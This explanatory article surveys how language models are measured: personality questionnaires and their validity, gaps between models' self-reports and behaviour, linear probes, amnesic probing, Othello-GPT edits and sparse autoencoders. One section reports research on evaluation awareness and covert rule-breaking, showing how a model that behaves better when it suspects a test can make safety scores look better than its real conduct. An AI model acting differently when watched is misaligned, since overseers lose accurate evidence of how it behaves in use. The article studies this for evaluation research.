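An average score can hide a tendency to agree with every statement. On a test with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, a respondent who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages on the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample, so a model that answered this way could get a "human-like" profile.

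The second experiment used the BFI-2, which has 12 items for each trait. The models gave nearly the same answers every time, so to get enough variation to correlate the items, the researchers had each model play 100 characters described in a few short statements, such as "I love to hike." They then looked for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. People's answers form five groups that match the five traits, but none of the three models' answers did, whether the researchers asked the questions one at a time or all in one conversation.

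They also measured how well standard descriptions of human personality fit the answers, on an index where 0.95 or more is acceptable. Treating each trait as a single factor fits people (0.79) and GPT-4 (0.78) about equally poorly. Splitting each trait into three narrower parts, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, raises the figure for people to 0.90 but lowers GPT-4's to 0.55.

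*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* uses the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" as an example. The item's loading on openness is 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so openness explains 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers and about 6 per cent in GPT-4's. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the GPT-4 figure comes from giving the model the same questionnaire 100 times without assigning it characters, and openness would be expected to vary little between repetitions.

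The result isn't confined to these old models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2025 study by Peereboom and colleagues also found factors that did not correspond to the human ones.

### Why internal consistency can still look good

Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of one scale agree with one another. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* standardised items with an average correlation of *r*,

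α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Testers usually accept a reliability of 0.7 or more. When Sühr and colleagues asked all the questions in one conversation, the average reliability across the five traits was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people.

Alpha can be this high without five separate traits because it uses only the correlations within a scale. Suppose a model plays some characters as likeable and others as unpleasant, and colours every answer accordingly. After the scorer has flipped the reversed items, each of the 60 items might correlate 0.5 with each of the others. Every 12-item scale then has

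α = (12 × 0.5) / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 6/6.5 ≈ 0.92

But the correlation between the totals of any two scales is also

(144 × 0.5) / (12 + 132 × 0.5) = 72/78 ≈ 0.92

The researcher has five consistent scores that all measure likeability.

Alpha also rises with the length of the test. With an average correlation of 0.1 between items, alpha is 0.57 for 12 items and 0.87 for 60. It can also miss a tendency to agree, because if a model adds one point to every answer for every character, the averages change but the correlations don't. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha can't be used to judge reliability until someone has shown that the items of a scale reflect one trait.

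### The case that some models pass

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, along with 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. They asked each question separately, in 1,250 versions that combined 50 short self-descriptions with different instructions and answer formats.

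To meet the criteria, a model's answers had to be internally consistent on each scale. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate strongly, and their average correlation had to be at least 0.40 higher than that between scores for different traits. Trait scores also had to relate to scores on the 11 other tests as they do in people. For example, agreeable characters should report less aggression.

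| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Average gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B, no instruction training | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Five of the 18 models reached the 0.40 gap. The scores aren't arbitrary, because all five had been trained to follow requests (instruction training), and none of the models without this training reached the gap.

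It is less clear what the tests measure. Both questionnaires ask for self-ratings, often in similar words, so they are not really separate methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense. A model can produce the expected correlations because it has learned from English text that a "talkative" person is likely to be "the life of the party." Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that the abilities behind language understanding also produce these results.

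Most of the relevant variation comes from the characters the model plays. If the same character scores high on extraversion in both questionnaires, the model has portrayed it consistently. That would be useful for writing a video game, but it isn't evidence that the model has a personality of its own. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic" and limit their claim to particular prompts. They also treat factor structure, the test that the other study's models failed, as a side question, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

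In a further experiment, they gave models instructions such as to be "extremely talkative", which changed both the models' questionnaire scores and the social media posts they wrote. This connects scores with behaviour, but the same instruction could have caused both changes, so it doesn't show that a questionnaire can predict what a model will do without such an instruction. St John's College, Cambridge covered the 2025 journal version of the study in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, where Serapio-García says that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world.

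### Attitude scores and realistic tasks

Jung and colleagues directly compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, treating each model as one respondent with no assigned character. Most models gave steady answers when the researchers reworded the items or changed the punctuation. Reversing the order of the answer options disrupted the answers more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19 per cent of the sexism items.

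The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). On this evidence alone, a researcher might have concluded that the tests were valid.

For sexism, the realistic task was to write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words such as "warm" and "leader". For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in whether they said they were white or black. The score was the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group, based on income, rent, unemployment and similar figures. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas. Across 16 models, the correlations between questionnaire scores and task scores were negative for sexism and racism, and negative or weakly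 positive for the five parts of morality.

The tasks also have faults as measuring instruments. The published list of words that count as stereotypically female includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A model could therefore get a higher sexism score just by using more possessive pronouns, since "her essays" adds to the count while "his essays" does not. The models' scores on the letters also barely differ, with 15 of the 16 falling between 1.50 and 1.75, where 1 means no difference between the sexes.

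The housing task separates the models much better, with scores from 0.01 to 3.21. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rises steadily with model size, from 0.86 to 3.21. But a model can steer white users to richer neighbourhoods only if it knows which ones are richer, and small models probably know less about San Antonio's districts. Larger models may also have learned to reject openly racist statements. Together these effects could produce a negative correlation even if there is no direct link between less racist answers and more racist conduct. Even so, a company that picked a model for its low racism score could choose one that treats black users worse.

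### A questionnaire written for language models

The poor match might come from describing language models with human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about language model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. The answers formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and the factors reappeared when he analysed the other half of the data.

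He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests that gave them an opportunity to show these traits. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three judge models rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and judge-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
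| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation of 0.09 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings would lower any correlation, but not enough to explain one this low. The human ratings of guardedness have a reliability of 0.62, so self-report could correlate with them at up to about √0.62 ≈ 0.79. The actual correlation is −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, describes itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

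Verbosity does better, with a correlation about 71 per cent of the highest that its ratings allow. But with only 25 models, its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicts how many words a model writes (0.12).

Self-reported responsiveness correlates at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against judge models alone would have thought it worked. The difference between the correlations is barely significant in a single test (*p* = 0.04), so it suggests that relying on judge models alone can mislead, but doesn't establish it.

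Contreras argues that the gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour can no longer be attributed to the use of human traits, and that the two are largely separate in current models. The first point is mostly right, since the items concern the behaviour of language models. But he derived the five factors from correlations among self-descriptions, and behaviour may vary along other dimensions. Models' answers also depend on the type of question. He wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible responses, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on agree-or-disagree items about the same topics (an average correlation of −0.07). Given how little the results from these two formats agree, it is unsurprising that neither predicts what the models do.

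### When the test changes the answer

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by the measurement itself, as when people tidy their homes before an inspection. In terms of invariance, the two groups are observations of the same model under test and in ordinary use. The model's answers depend on the group even though the trait hasn't changed.

Aadesh Salecha and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model's score on a personality test can depend on how many questions it sees at once. When they showed models more Big Five questions together, the test became easier to recognise and the answers moved further towards what people consider desirable, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations. Reversing questions so that agreement indicated the opposite trait reduced the shift but didn't remove it, so a tendency to agree was only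 part of the cause.

This can't be the main explanation of the gap between self-report and behaviour, because Contreras presented each item separately, and so did Jung and colleagues. But a single item can still prompt a guarded answer. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

Reactivity matters more in safety tests, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run. They counted the model as aware when it treated its task as a test in its written reasoning. They also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert rule-breaking.

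Some arithmetic shows what such a rise could do to a safety score. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the cases in which it doesn't suspect a test, and in 2 per cent of those in which it does. The measured rate is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 10 ≈ 9.8 per cent

before the rise in awareness and

0.206 × 2 + 0.794 × 10 ≈ 8.4 per cent

after it. The model seems to have improved, though its conduct in each situation is the same as before. The true effect could be larger, because a model may register signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

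### Abandon the human tests or adapt them?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* argues that researchers should stop giving models human tests and build new tests for them. Psychologists choose a test's items and fit its scoring to a particular human population, so the scores have no established meaning outside that population. Traits such as anxiety may also mean nothing in a language model, and models may differ from one another in ways that people don't.

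The proposal also has unsolved problems. To calibrate a new test, researchers need a representative sample of language models, but nobody knows what that would be because so many models are closely related. Developers may also replace most of the models in the sample before researchers finish calibrating the test.

Lin would instead adapt human tests by keeping the theory behind a trait, removing wording that makes sense only for people, tying the questions to observable outputs, and validating the adapted test anew. The evidence needed depends on the claim. Researchers who use a model only to label survey answers need to show that it agrees with human coders, but they need much more evidence to say that it has a psychological trait. Jung and colleagues also favour adaptation. The theory behind their sexism questionnaire, for instance, separates open hostility from a protective attitude that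 treats women as weak, and a test written from scratch might leave out the protective attitude.

Contreras replaced the human traits with new ones but kept the self-ratings, and the scores still failed to predict behaviour. This suggests that new traits alone may not be enough. Anyone who wants to know how a model will behave would do much the same work under either proposal, collecting the model's responses to realistic requests and checking the scoring as carefully as they would check a questionnaire.

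To claim that a model is more agreeable or less prejudiced than people, a researcher needs a test that both can take and evidence that it works the same way for both. A test that only makes sense for models can't support that claim. In Sühr and colleagues' data, no model's answers fit the human pattern well enough to begin the formal test of invariance.

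## If information can be read from a model's activations, does the model use it?

Language models' answers to questionnaires are a poor guide to what they do. A researcher can skip the questions and look for a property in the model's activations, usually with a linear probe. Suppose she wants to know whether a model registers that a film review is favourable. She collects 1,000 reviews, labels each one 1 (favourable) or 0 (unfavourable), runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer as a list of numbers *h*. The probe estimates the probability that a review is favourable as

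P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the products. If *h* = (1.5, 0.5), *w* = (1.2, −0.4) and *b* = −0.5, the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, and P is 0.75.

An algorithm adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the probe's errors on, say, 800 of the reviews, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on the other 200. A high score shows that someone can use this probe on these activations to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, at least for reviews of the same kind.

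A researcher also needs to know what score to expect without the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted probes to BERT, a language model from 2018. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right for 93.5 per cent of words, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1 per cent. Their probe for grammatical relations scored 76.0 per cent, which is more impressive because always giving the most common label would have scored 11.4 per cent.

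### Present, readable and used

People can draw three different claims from a good probe score: that the information is present in the activations, that a simple probe can read it, and that the model uses it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines each claim formally and gives small examples in which one holds without the next. The examples below are simplified versions of theirs, except for the one about linear probes.

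Information is present if knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the property Z. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

where H is the average uncertainty in bits. Let Z be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so that H(Z) = 2 bits, and let the network store only the square of Z. Someone who sees a 4 knows that Z is −2 or 2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry 1 bit of information about Z, but no probe of any kind can recover its sign.

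A linear probe can also fail to read information that is fully present in the activations. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property is whether they differ. The activations determine the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer can get all four right.

A model uses information stored in its activations if its output changes when an experimenter changes the stored value and leaves everything else alone. For example, a network might store two unrelated numbers, M and Z, but output only the sign of Z. A probe could read M perfectly, even though changing M would never affect the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that networks store concepts as directions among their activations, also separates the claim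 that information can be read linearly from the claim that the model uses it.

Showing that a model's activations contain some piece of information establishes little, because the input already contains so much. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a complex enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

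### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 independent tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms. Researchers can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, for example by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), but the salmon analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

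Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose the same kind of check for neural networks, in which researchers run the full analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism and see whether the analysis still produces an explanation. They gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable (*p* < 0.05, uncorrected), and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

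Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn to associate the pattern produced by "awful" with bad reviews.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. When they randomised the classifier's weights, some maps still looked plausible. A map that looks equally convincing for a trained and an untrained network is poor evidence of what the trained one learned.

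Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can fail. Gurnee and Tegmark's attempt to read the coordinates of places from a model's activations can illustrate all four.

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on chance, such as which towns ended up in the sample, or on a missing correction for multiple tests.
- **Poor fit:** even the best explanation of the allowed kind is inaccurate, as it would be if coordinates had no linear relation to the activations.
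- **Several explanations that fit equally well:** a model with a real map and a model with only a list of countries might give the same probe score.
- **A mismatch between quantity and claim:** the researcher measures how well a probe reads coordinates but reports that the model computes or uses them.

More data and ordinary statistics help reduce estimation error. Comparisons with random networks can expose much of the mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed, but they can't distinguish between explanations that fit the data equally well. This problem, called non-identifiability, also affects experiments that alter the network.

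### Comparing a probe with random networks

To turn the salmon check into a statistical test, Méloux and colleagues make B randomised copies of the network, fit a new probe to each and compare the scores. If T is the score on the trained network,

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equivalent to another random copy. With 100 random copies, each of the 101 networks would be equally likely to have the best score. The trained one would come first by chance with probability 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is the smallest *p*-value the test can give. If three random copies matched or beat it, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

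The number of copies matters more when a researcher tests many layers. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires a *p*-value of at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042 for each layer. No layer could meet that threshold with 100 random copies, however good its probe was, so the researcher would need at least 239.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers.

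The test for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, used single words from 500 sentences. The trained model again beat the baseline of always giving the most common label, but only its middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

The third experiment repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's work on places with Pythia-160m, a model with about 160 million weights. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

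A difference of so many standard deviations is very unlikely to be luck, but it can still be small, because the random networks' scores hardly vary. The model seems to add some spatial information to what the embeddings hold, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much the layers add. We also can't use the figure of 0.45 to work out how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's 91 per cent came from embeddings, since their largest model had over 400 times as many weights.

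The place experiment tests whether the trained layers add anything to trained embeddings, while the BERT experiments test whether training adds anything at all. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to say which kind of randomisation they used.

### What a failed test leaves open

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. The early layers of BERT did no better than random networks on parts of speech, but Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that those layers lack information about them. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training has added to the probe's score, so it can't show whether the model uses information that was already in the input, which it may well do.

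A probe can also fail because the experiment is too small. Su and Zhang studied networks for inferring a drone's intentions from video. They tested whether the activations reveal how fast the drone is approaching or receding, and the best correlation was only 0.08. But their clips were so few and so closely related that the test had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.6 or higher. The result rules out a very strong linear relation, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

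### Random labels instead of random networks

An older check keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang studied probes for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

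| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, a language model from 2018. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise.

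Critics soon objected that the control task is too unlike the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but always has the same tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy only for the control task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which two checks disagreed. Its new kind of probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the study. A comparison with random networks had suggested the opposite. The activations contain the identity of the word, and a probe that is good at reading it will do well on both tasks. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, whereas Hewitt and Liang had assumed that success on random tags could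 come only from the probe.

Other proposals change what the researcher scores. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or a lot of data then gets a worse score, even if it ends up just as accurate. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the gain over a baseline:

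gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline alone)

With the embeddings as the baseline, this asks what a later layer adds to them, much as the Pythia experiment did.

Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. They now also design control labels to test for the particular shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50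 of the main probes beat their controls, which is good evidence that they detect more than position. A control that assigned random tags to words would not have shown this.

### Removing the information

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar and colleagues tested use by deleting the information and measuring the damage. They fitted a linear probe for a property and removed the direction *w* that it relied on:

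*h*′ = *h* − [(*w*·*h*) / (*w*·*w*)] × *w*

For *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). They then fitted another probe to what was left, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. (If the property has many labels, each round removes several directions.) They then put the altered activations back into BERT and checked how well it predicted words. Removing any direction can make BERT's predictions worse, so they also removed an equal number of random directions as a control.

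| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal (%) | Word prediction, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
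| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. Removing part-of-speech information lowered that accuracy much more than removing random directions did, which is strong evidence that BERT uses the information. Probes also identified the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the baseline of about 59 per cent, but removing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy, so the test gives no evidence that BERT uses it to predict words.

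The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than the drop from 94 to 7 per cent suggests. The experiment removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random reduced accuracy almost as much. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.7 per cent. By their own rule, this result is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations at that point.

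Hiding the word also changed the result for the end of a phrase. Removing information about where a phrase ends now lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 for random removal. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT may use a piece of information in one task and not in another.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the damage from removing that property. With only six properties, that correlation is too uncertain to support a general rule. The phrase results alone show that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

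Deletion removes only what linear probes can find, so a model might still get the information in another form. It also removes anything that correlates with the property, so a drop in accuracy may come from losing something else. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the labels back to the model and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations.

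### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

A stronger test is to change the information to a specific new value and predict what the model will do. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) reports that 99.98 per cent of the model's moves were legal even when the training games left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. The model can't have been merely recalling games, but it might have chosen legal moves without keeping track of the board.

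Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this result could mislead, because the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned enough of the rules to work out the board from it.

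Editing the activations can separate these possibilities. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Turning a single disc from black to white therefore changes which moves are legal, and the experimenter can work out the new legal moves before running the model. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match that board. If only the probe had been computing the board, there would have been no reason to expect the model's predictions to change in this way.

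The result is more informative than worse play after deletion would be. Many kinds of interference could make a model play worse, but few would make it play correctly for a board that differs from the real one by a single disc. The result doesn't show that the researchers found the only place where the model stores the board, or the full procedure by which it picks a move.

### When is an activation a representation?

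Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". Philosophers usually mean something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
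- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a complete definition. The third matters because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

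A probe's accuracy on new examples supports only the information criterion. Deleting or editing the information can provide evidence that the model uses it. The probe's errors can help researchers find misrepresentation. If a probe labels the noun "waltzes" as a verb, the probe may be wrong, or it may have correctly read a mistake by the model. An accuracy score counts both cases as probe errors. To tell them apart, a researcher could edit the activation so that the probe reads it as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, that is evidence that the model was wrong and the probe was right.

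The coordinates in Pythia-160m meet the information criterion, but that experiment didn't test the other two criteria. The evidence from Othello-GPT is stronger. After its activations are edited to represent a board that differs from the real one, the model predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. For the task of predicting legal moves, that is good evidence for all three criteria.

Yetman objects to two parts of this account. One is that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other, and he thinks calling the map a representation should help explain all of those trips. His own conditions therefore require that the information support robust behaviour related to the property, whatever the task. But an experimenter should still name the task, because in the phrase experiments on BERT, testing only one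 task could have given the wrong impression of the other. Evidence from several tasks would support the more general claim.

He also sees no need for the misrepresentation criterion. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works well for a driver who uses only highways, so errors in a representation need not cause failures. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out requirements for attributing beliefs to a model, also calls the criterion redundant for its purposes. Harding accepts that errors need not cause failures, but Yetman's example doesn't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong. The ripples in the pond, by contrast, carry information about the letters but can't misrepresent them.

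Even an activation that meets all three criteria may not show what a model's goals or beliefs are. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. A probe that reliably detects the two concepts can't distinguish these cases, so researchers who want to know a model's goals would need to probe for whole propositions and for the model's attitude to them.

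## Do sparse autoencoders find features of the model or products of the method?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, whereas a probe can only be used to look for a property that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. The SAE produces a list of directions from a large collection of activations, and researchers then try to interpret each direction. They turned to SAEs because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons, each as a direction among the activations, with only a few active at once. If that is right, SAEs might recover the features, because they break activations into sums of a few directions.

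### Training the dictionary and naming its entries

An SAE has a dictionary of *m* entries called latents. Latent *i* has an encoder direction *e*ᵢ, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction *d*ᵢ of length 1, which it contributes to the reconstruction. In the simplest version, for activations *x*,

*z*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

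where *b*ᵢ and *c* are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with the latents' total activation, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose *x* = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild *x* as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single latent because its penalty is lower.

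This version is called a ReLU SAE. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents for each input, BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a firing threshold for each latent.

Neither term of the loss refers to meaning or to what the network does with the activations. Researchers add the meaning afterwards by collecting the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and having a language model describe what they share. A second model then uses the description to predict which new texts will make the latent fire, and the quality of its predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score. If the description is "legal citations" and the predictions are good, researchers commonly say the network has a legal-citation feature.

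### An instrument that is itself learned

A thermometer's designers decide how it turns heat into a reading. An SAE's designers choose a loss and some data, and training produces the rest. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a requirement for such instruments called measurement stability. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two instruments from equally legitimate runs of the same learning process, then

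*m*₁(*o*) ≈ *m*₂(*o*)

has to hold for every observation *o*, in every setting where the quantity keeps its meaning. The sign ≈ allows for harmless differences, such as Celsius against Fahrenheit. For SAEs, the order of the latents would be a harmless difference.

Žliobaitė's example uses readings from air-quality sensors to infer temperature. Two linear models, trained on different but overlapping sets of sensors, had similar errors on later data and were about equally robust to added noise. But the difference between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the true temperature, so they were not interchangeable as thermometers.

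The example is a little artificial, because the two models had different inputs by design. It also shows the limits of the requirement. Temperature is real even if two learned thermometers disagree about it, and Žliobaitė accepts that the quantity remains well defined. Instability counts against treating either model's output as *the* measurement, but stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. A researcher can check a learned thermometer against an ordinary one, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's features, so agreement between training runs matters more as evidence.

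### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested that agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, and both similarities were at least 0.7.

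SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160m shared 42 per cent of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

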